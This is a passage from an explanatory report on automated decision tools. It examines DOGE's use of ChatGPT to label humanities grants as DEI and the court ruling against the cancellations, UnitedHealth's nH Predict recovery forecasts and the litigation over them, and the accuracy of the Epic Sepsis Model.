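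Two grants about veterans are another example. One was for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan. The other was for discussions of literature about war with veterans, serving soldiers and, in separate forums, people in West Texas. ChatGPT labelled the first as DEI because it would recognise the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and the second as not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". Each answer looks plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the label depended on the veterans' ancestry, which is how McMahon read them. The projects also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

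Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. One was a grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina, supposedly flagged because better preservation would give "diverse audiences" more access to the collection, a reason that would apply to such equipment at any museum.

### What a small labelled sample would have shown

Fox could have tested the prompt in an afternoon. He would first have had to write down what counted as DEI, with some borderline examples. Two people who knew the agency's programmes could then have labelled perhaps a hundred randomly chosen descriptions, separately and without seeing ChatGPT's answers. If the two often disagreed, the definition would have needed more work. If they agreed with each other but not with ChatGPT, the prompt would have been at fault.

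Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. Suppose one "Yes" in five was wrong. The chance that 50 randomly chosen "Yes" answers would all be right is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. If only one in twenty was wrong, a sample of 50 would still include at least one mistake 92% of the time.

ChatGPT was also likely to make many mistakes, because staff had already judged that the N/A grants had nothing to do with DEI. If the staff were mostly right, the base rate of DEI-related grants in this group was low. If one in twenty was related, even a tool with 95% sensitivity and specificity would be wrong about half the grants it flagged, and nobody had shown that ChatGPT with this prompt came close to those figures.

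The staff ratings could have served as a rough test of the prompt. Fox could have compared how often it produced a "Yes" for grants that staff had rated high and for those they had rated N/A. If the two rates were similar, a "Yes" would carry almost no information. The ratings were hurried judgments about loosely defined subjects, so the comparison would not have given a reliable error rate.

A second quick test is to change one detail of a description and run it through the model again. Replacing "Chinese American veterans" with "Texan veterans" would have shown whether ancestry alone could change the label. A changed label would have alerted the government to a legal problem as well as a technical one.

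The plaintiffs' lawyers eventually did something like a sample check when they showed McDonald some of the rationales while he was under oath. He rejected several. For example, ChatGPT had linked a project to digitise "flap books", old books with movable paper parts, to "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

Whether an earlier test would have changed anything depends on what Fox wanted from the tool. He testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and that the review was meant to find more grants to cancel. Someone looking for reasons to cancel grants may not see a false flag as a mistake. Testing a sample can measure errors, but someone with authority must also want to reduce them.

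### Who could have stopped the cancellations

McDonald was the obvious person to check the cancellations, because the law gave the chair authority over the agency's grants and he received the spreadsheets with the labels and rationales before the notices went out. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

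McDonald didn't know where the rationales came from, but he noticed that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". According to Rogelberg, he also called many of the projects "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and noted that DOGE had given reducing the deficit as a second reason for the cuts. But in the same email he told Fox, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation.

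McDonald's check therefore failed for a different reason from the checks in the face-search cases. The judge who signed the warrant for Dillon's arrest had authority but, if the complaint is right, lacked information. McDonald knew enough to spot bad answers, but he had lost control of the decision. DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed his name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency's official channels. He was not even an approver in Baum and Laux's sense, because the process used his name without requiring his approval.

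McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She concluded that he was powerless in practice. Her conclusion is persuasive about how DOGE treated him, but he still had the legal authority to refuse, and he let DOGE use his name. On 31 March Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a pressure tactic. McDonald might have resisted harder if he had known this.

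The others who normally review grants had no chance to intervene. The government conceded that members of the National Council took no part in the cancellations. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, had helped compile the staff ratings, but he told one grantee that staff "didn't realize it was happening".

Grantees, including the historian of plastics, could not correct a mistaken label either, because they did not know about it. The standard notice cited the president's agenda and said that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification process impossible. It did not mention ChatGPT or a DEI label.

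The court identified only Fox and Cavanaugh as people who both understood how the process worked and could stop it. The government could not point to any case in which Fox had reviewed one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales, disagreed and spared the grant. This shows that there was no effective check between the chatbot's answer and the list. It is not clear evidence of automation bias, because Fox defended several of the labels under oath and may have agreed with them.

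For months the court could not see the process either. The government first produced 27 documents as its full record of the decision. None of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce more, and the roughly 3,700 documents that followed included the first evidence of ChatGPT's role.

### Why better labels would not have made the cuts lawful

McMahon ridiculed ChatGPT's answers for pages in the opinion, but the ruling does not depend on their being wrong. McMahon wrote that what mattered was DOGE's attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not its labels were coherent. A more accurate classifier would have helped DOGE find those ideas more efficiently.

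Her first ground was that DOGE had no legal power to choose or cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the chair, and the president could not transfer it to DOGE by executive order. This objection would apply even if DOGE's staff had read every application carefully.

She also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants pay for private people's work rather than the government's own message, so officials may not withdraw them because they dislike the views expressed. McMahon found that DOGE did this when it cancelled grants for being DEI, and that it also penalised grantees for a perceived association with the Biden administration.

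The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. The keyword list included "Black", "tribal" and "gay", and hundreds of ChatGPT's rationales relied on a race, sex or other protected trait. *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, adds that DOGE ran no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". A definition limited to, say, staff training programmes might have avoided some of this discrimination, but it would not have given DOGE the authority it lacked or allowed it to punish a viewpoint.

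Better labels would probably have saved few grants. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had identified as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, which leaves roughly 400 cancelled without the label. Since DOGE kept only about 40, a grant without the label still had about a nine in ten chance of being cancelled.

The government argued that a court that handles contract claims should hear the case, because the grants were agreements to pay money. It relied on two recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court. McMahon replied that the plaintiffs were asserting constitutional rights, not suing for payment. On free speech, the government argued that it need not subsidise every kind of expression. McMahon agreed with that principle, but said that the precedents concerned limits that Congress had set. Congress had instead directed the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity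 and to give particular regard to underrepresented scholars.

The government also denied that it had classified grants by protected traits, and said the cuts promoted merit and reduced waste. McMahon found that the evidence flatly contradicted the denial. She also found no sign that anyone had compared the grants on merit, which would have been difficult without reading the applications.

The judge did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test in US law for careless agency decisions. The Supreme Court's orders had cast doubt on her power to hear that claim, and it would not have won the plaintiffs anything further. The case therefore does not establish that an agency must validate a chatbot before using it in this way.

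### The argument that ChatGPT made the classification

The government suggested that ChatGPT, rather than the government itself, had done any classifying by viewpoint. Fox called the chatbot's answers an "intermediary step". A version of this argument is reasonable, because an official who asks a chatbot for background and then makes an independent judgment has not necessarily adopted everything in the reply.

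McMahon rejected the argument on the facts of this case. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers without any meaningful review. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a court filing. In her view, AI-generated classifications become a government's own under the constitution when it adopts them as part of an official action. She added that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

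The same reasoning bears on the choice of a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI had not specified ChatGPT as a tool for deciding which humanities grants to end, so there was no performance figure for that purpose. By inventing the purpose, DOGE took on the job of finding out whether the tool was fit for it. (In some circumstances, EU law makes a deployer who changes a system's purpose legally responsible as its provider.)

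### The order and the appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. She barred it from cancelling the same grants again on the same grounds, but left the agency free to act against individual grantees for lawful reasons. Her order does not require immediate payment. By 30 June 2026 the agency had begun restoring grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

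The government appealed on 6 July to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* also records a 5 August order on legal fees. The plaintiffs had asked McMahon to hold back 15% of the restored money in case their lawyers won a share of it. She set the reserve at 2.5%, partly because money withheld could not fund the work the agency had originally approved.

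## A forecast of recovery time used to end insurance cover

nH Predict is software that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, describes it as a guide to help families and care providers plan, whereas OpenAI had not specified ChatGPT for judging grants. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Patients and former employees say that managers then used the forecast as the date for ending payment, which UnitedHealth denies.

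The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. The plans must still cover what traditional Medicare covers, which can include up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital.

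Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet, first reported the story in four articles in 2023, which appear in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Their sources were internal documents and former employees, most of whom were anonymous.

### How the forecast works

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to use a spoon or the toilet. The software searches a database of six million past patients for similar people. Within minutes, it estimates how many hours of therapy the patient will need and how many days they will stay. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

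naviHealth has not published any study of how accurate these forecasts are. Several former employees nevertheless told Ross and Herman that the software helped them understand what a patient was likely to need. It also addressed a real problem, because some nursing homes had for decades kept patients longer than necessary and billed Medicare for it.

### Why an accurate average can cut off the wrong patients

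In an invented example, the software gives ten patients the same forecast, but they need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 18, 30 and 45 days of care. The average is 17 days, so a forecast of 17 days is exactly right for the group. But if the insurer stops paying for everybody after day 17, the three patients who recover most slowly lose 42 days of necessary care between them, and one of them loses 28.

The database also records how long people stayed, which may not be how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people leave nursing homes early because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. If insurers cut some of those stays short, the forecasts for later patients will also be too short. naviHealth would not describe the database in enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious this problem is.

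Medicare's test is whether the particular patient still needs skilled care, which includes intravenous treatment. Nursing-home representatives told the US Senate about a patient for whom nH Predict had forecast a stay of 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days beyond that. Such a doctor's order is far better evidence of one patient's need than an average over other people.

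### From planning guide to staff target

According to documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth wanted case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the forecast days. It narrowed the target to less than 1% in 2023. The company applied the target to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, so if the forecasts for ten patients came to 100 days, those patients could stay 101 days in total.

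A target for the total number of days does not require a case manager to end cover for any particular patient. In the invented example, the ten patients need 170 days and the forecasts add up to 170, so a case manager could give each patient the right care and still meet the target. But the total also varies by chance. One case manager told STAT of having 27 patients at a time. If 27 patients varied as much as the ten in the example, their total would typically be about 13% above or below the forecast. Even with a perfect forecast and perfect care, the case manager would miss a 1% target nearly half the time. The only reliable way to meet it would be to move patients out by the forecast date.

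naviHealth's spokesperson said that the target came from company-wide data, was one of several measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Across a whole company, chance variation mostly cancels out and a 1% target makes more sense. But the documents also put the target in a case manager's own performance goals, and a staff presentation tracked individual results month by month. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that naviHealth fired her partly for missing it. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

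A naviHealth training document told staff how to respond when a nurse thought a patient could not safely leave the nursing home. Staff were to explain that the forecast was already based on a comparison with similar people, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said this was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but it also left the nursing home to prove that the average was wrong for that patient.

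### The doctor who signs the denial

UnitedHealth has consistently replied that medical directors, who are doctors, make every decision to deny cover using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool does not decide coverage. In Baum and Laux's terms, the medical director is an approver, because no denial can go out without a medical director's decision.

This can be true even if the forecast has a large influence. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the forecast date. The case manager then assembled the file and, with that date in mind, recommended more care or a denial. In 2021 employees complained that a medical reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for longer stays. A supervisor answered that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told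 STAT that the company did not know of these complaints and trains its reviewers to read the whole file.

The case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, is harder to reconcile with the company's reply. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or use the toilet alone. Records show that a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast in arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". However, this happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and Walter had a different insurer. The tool's forecasts seem to have influenced some denials before the reported targets existed.

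### What the Senate investigation adds

Democratic majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers for their report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The report gives figures for prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care before it starts. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. Its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% over the same period.

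The timing suggests that naviHealth's arrival contributed to the rise, but not that nH Predict caused it. The refused requests were for admission, whereas nH Predict mainly forecasts when a stay should end. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not make decisions about admission, but one current and one former employee told STAT that staff used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. naviHealth also had rules that sent requests from most permanent nursing-home residents straight to a doctor who, the employees said, usually refused them. Such rules could have raised the refusal rate without any algorithm.

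### Appeals as a control point

A patient who loses cover can appeal, first through a fast review by an outside contractor and eventually before a judge. The fast review is a control point because it can restore payment while the patient is still in the nursing home, but its effect may not last. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a supervisor had her request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could start another review. She said another denial nearly always followed. naviHealth replied that a patient's situation can change between denials, for example when someone installs a ramp at home, and that it sometimes disagrees with the contractor.

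Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 but lost a third within days. He went home with a fever, and the next morning his wife could barely wake him. He spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. His case does not establish that an earlier discharge date caused the illness, but it shows that two successful appeals delayed his discharge only briefly.

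The slower appeals are decided too late to provide care. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare ended payment shortly after the 15 days the algorithm had forecast, while she still could not put weight on the leg. She lost her first two appeals. Her daughter kept her in the nursing home anyway, at a cost of almost $40,000, and in November a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. The ruling could refund the family because they had found a way to cover the bill, but it could not have restored the therapy missed by a patient who had gone home for lack of money.

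An insurer could also learn from appeals which of its decisions are wrong. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials likely to lead to an appeal. An internal email described the aim as making the correct decision early. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the company was more interested in denials that patients would contest than in wrongful denials generally. Whatever the motive, a model trained on past appeals would predict which patients are likely to object, so an insurer that used it to correct decisions would mostly help patients like those who had appealed before.

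### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The patients suing UnitedHealth claim in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that nH Predict has a known error rate of 90%. They base this on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal.

Taken together, these two figures say almost nothing about the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. In general,

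share of denials that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

where a is the share appealed, r is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the unknown share of wrong decisions among denials that nobody appealed. If all the unappealed denials were right, the total would be 0.002 × 0.9, or 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, it would be 99.98%. The plaintiffs' 90% requires u to be 90% as well, so that people who appeal are typical of those who do not.

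Appealed denials are probably not representative of all denials. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate overstate the overall error rate. But some of the sickest patients have nobody to appeal for them, and their denials may be among the worst. Reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. An appeal can succeed because the nursing home sends better records, and it can fail even when the patient is right, as Millam's did twice before a judge found in her favor. Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would measure the insurer's whole process, not the accuracy of the forecast.

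Both of the plaintiffs' figures are weak. They make the 90% claim only "upon information and belief", and UnitedHealth denies it. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. Plaintiffs in a similar case against another insurer, Humana, use the same figure in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024).

An appeal rate of 0.2% is certainly too low for decisions to end rehabilitation. Ross and Herman cite official data showing more than 227,000 fast appeals against such decisions by Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. If patients appealed only 0.2% of these decisions, the plans would have ended rehabilitation more than 113 million times that year, in a programme with about 31 million members. A higher appeal rate would make the reversal rate a better guide to how many denials were wrong. If patients appealed half of all denials and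 won 90% of the time, between 45% and 95% of denials would be wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

A random audit would measure how often denials are wrong, however few patients had appealed. If doctors who had no stake in the result and had not seen the forecast re-examined 400 random denials and found 80 to be wrong, the error rate would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar for prior authorisation. Its reviewers re-examined a random sample of refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rates people quote from appeals, but it still affects a large number of patients. An audit of decisions to end nursing-home stays could find a different rate.

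### The lawsuit in late 2026

The case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealthcare had written in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

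In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not settle whether the tool decides coverage. It lets the company withhold the source code and underlying data, because the contract claims do not depend on them. The plaintiffs could therefore win without anyone finding out how accurate the forecasts are.

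UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the alleged error rate and 1% target, and denies that the company punished staff for departing from the forecast. It adds that the court has not certified a class, so the named plaintiffs cannot yet represent other patients. At a hearing on 1 September, the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the *Minute Entry* (2026). When the answer was filed, nobody had yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

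### Rules that reserve denials for clinicians

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from each patient's individual circumstances. Medicare officials told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. This principle predates the software. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy.

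The word "alone" leaves the same gap as a police rule against arresting someone solely on the basis of a face search. A doctor's signature adds a second step but is weak protection if the doctor has not read the file or the case manager has a target to meet. The Senate subcommittee recommended stronger rules to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers. One simple way to do this would be to ban judging staff by how far they depart from the forecast.

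The early results are not encouraging, though they concern admissions rather than the end of stays. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites new findings by the inspector general that Humana was refusing 13.5% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities by June 2024, up from 6.3% in 2022. The senators asked the insurers how many patients had received notices ending their cover, how many had appealed and won, and how many of those winners had then received another notice.

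Some states have written similar rules for the insurers they regulate. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and requires that person to consider the patient's own history. These laws do little for patients like Millam because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

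In January 2026 Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted authorisation, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in six states. Within traditional Medicare, the trial applies to a short list of treatments that the government considers prone to overuse, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations. Private companies use AI to help assess requests, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules. Human review is therefore required where a mistake would deny care, while requests that clearly qualify can be approved quickly.

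Under the trial, the companies also receive a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary treatment, adjusted for the quality of their work. In its early years, naviHealth made insurers a similar offer, proposing to manage their members' care after a hospital stay and share in any savings.

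## A hospital sepsis alarm with too many errors

Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model as its maker intended, to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, but the warnings were often wrong or late. This case differs from the dispute over nH Predict, which is about whether managers turned a planning guide into a deadline.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which inflammation damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in patients without sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates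 each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, so a few hours' warning could matter a great deal.

### From the patient's record to an alert

Many American hospitals keep their records in software made by Epic Systems. The company's chief executive has said that it serves 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). In 2018 Epic released a sepsis model that runs inside this software.

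The model is a logistic regression. It gives each item it uses from the patient's record a fixed weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. One item is whether the patient has had antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at the University of Michigan, described the score in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

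When the score reaches a threshold, the patient's medical team receives an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6. Taken at face value, a score of 6 means a 6% chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours, so many alerts would be false even if every score were correct. That threshold can still be sensible. By the rule given earlier, acting at 6% treats a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a needless check, which may take only a few minutes.

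### What the 2021 validation found

In 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published an external validation, which is a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The score reached 6 in 6,971 stays (18%), but it never reached 6 in 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

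| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, and the specificity was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. The positive predictive value was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. The formula given earlier yields the same value from the sensitivity, specificity and base rate.

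The researchers also reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an average similar to Michigan's result, 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

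The 1,709 cases the model missed did not necessarily go untreated, because doctors and nurses were watching the same patients. Staff had given antibiotics in good time in 660 of the 843 cases the model caught. An alert might have helped in the other 183 cases, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning a hospital should do first. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that such a low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, and that doctors and nurses on the ward should have a higher one. It also said that the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and would probably have found 183 who might otherwise have been missed.

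The objection about the threshold is weak. A threshold of six was within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan was using it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since a warning is useful only when staff have not already acted. But the study could not show that staff would have treated these patients sooner if they had seen an alert.

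Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited research at Prisma Health, a hospital group, that associated the model with fewer deaths. Five years later, Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested the model had improved outcomes. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes and that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

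### How the definition of sepsis changes the score

No single test can confirm that a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition. Epic had used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh called that definition "imprecise", partly because it did not reflect what matters to patients, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

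To measure how much the choice of definition matters, Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits, using a later version of the model. By Sepsis-3, a definition common in research, 2.9% of patients had sepsis. By the definition behind the US government's hospital quality measure, 1.2% did. The AUROC was higher for the government's definition (0.94 against 0.89), but the positive predictive value was lower (6.8% against 11.4%). The model was better at ranking patients by the government's definition, but so few patients met it that a larger share of alerts were false.

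### Warnings that come after the doctor

Clinicians often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the formal criteria. They may order a blood culture, measure lactate (a chemical that builds up when organs lack oxygen) or start antibiotics. These orders go into the record, where a model can use them. Kamran and colleagues tested how much the Epic model depended on such orders, using 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital and the same threshold of 6.

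| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appears to perform well when all its scores are counted, but it did no better than chance when only the scores from before staff had acted were counted. This is partly because early scores are based on less information. A blood culture order is also only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking. But staff usually ordered one before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, doing so in 85% of the sepsis cases.

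*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar delays in two county emergency departments. Half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Alert fatigue

At Michigan, a clinician who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis. That workload may be tolerable, but the score changes all day, and a patient who is well at the first check may be ill a few hours later. According to Healthcare Innovation, staff who responded to every alert would have made 109 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

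Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that are false or unnecessary. It complicates the cost rule, which assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. If repeated false alarms make a nurse slower to answer the next alert, or more likely to ignore it, their harm includes the delay or missed case when that alert is true. Suppose a threshold catches 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on 90% of the true alerts. Staff then act on 54% of all sepsis cases. If a lower threshold catches 80% of cases but the extra alerts reduce the response rate to 60%, staff act on only 48%.

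Researchers have measured alert fatigue indirectly, for example by counting alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the total number of daily alerts at these hospitals rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The paper also reports that Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the patients were sicker, but staff need time to respond to correct alerts too.

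Many of the trainee doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* examined a different alert, used in a children's intensive care unit. It went off more than twice as often as the staff wanted, and routine breathing treatments caused about 15% of the alerts. If a nurse did not fill in the follow-up form correctly, the alert kept coming back.

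Alert counts and complaints show that staff face many alerts, but not that they miss sepsis as a result. To test that, a hospital would have to record how staff respond to each alert and check whether they respond less often, or more slowly, to true alerts when they receive many alerts overall.

### TREWS and the confirmed alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) records such responses. When it flags a patient, a clinician evaluates the alert and confirms or dismisses it. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a simpler pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

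Over two years, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and flagged 82% of the sepsis cases. Doctors or senior clinical staff evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The 38% is not directly comparable with a positive predictive value of 12%, because a clinician can confirm a false alert or dismiss a true one. Clinicians may also be more inclined to see sepsis because the software flagged it.

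When clinicians confirmed an alert promptly, the patient was treated sooner and was less likely to die than when they confirmed it later. This is encouraging but does not prove that TREWS saved lives, because clinicians may confirm the easier cases first.

Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to recognise and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 30% of the others, and confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Of the 1,100 patients with prompt confirmation, 140 die, or 13%. Of the other 900, 160 die, or 18%. Prompt confirmation appears to save lives only because clinicians confirm more of the lower-risk cases.

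Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age and blood pressure, but the record may not show how obvious a case looked at the bedside. In the TREWS data, use of the system also depended strongly on the clinician, and clinicians who answer alerts quickly may give better care in other ways. Randomly assigning patients or wards to have the alerts would deal with both problems.

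*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. But hospitals often train staff and change their treatment routines at the same time, which could explain some of the reduction.

### The newer Epic model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees and can be trained on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems.

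The new version performed better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It also seems to have largely overcome the timing problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no fall for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotics, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate test.

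There are still many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold needed | Sepsis rate | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 3.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 1.8% | 96% | 20% |

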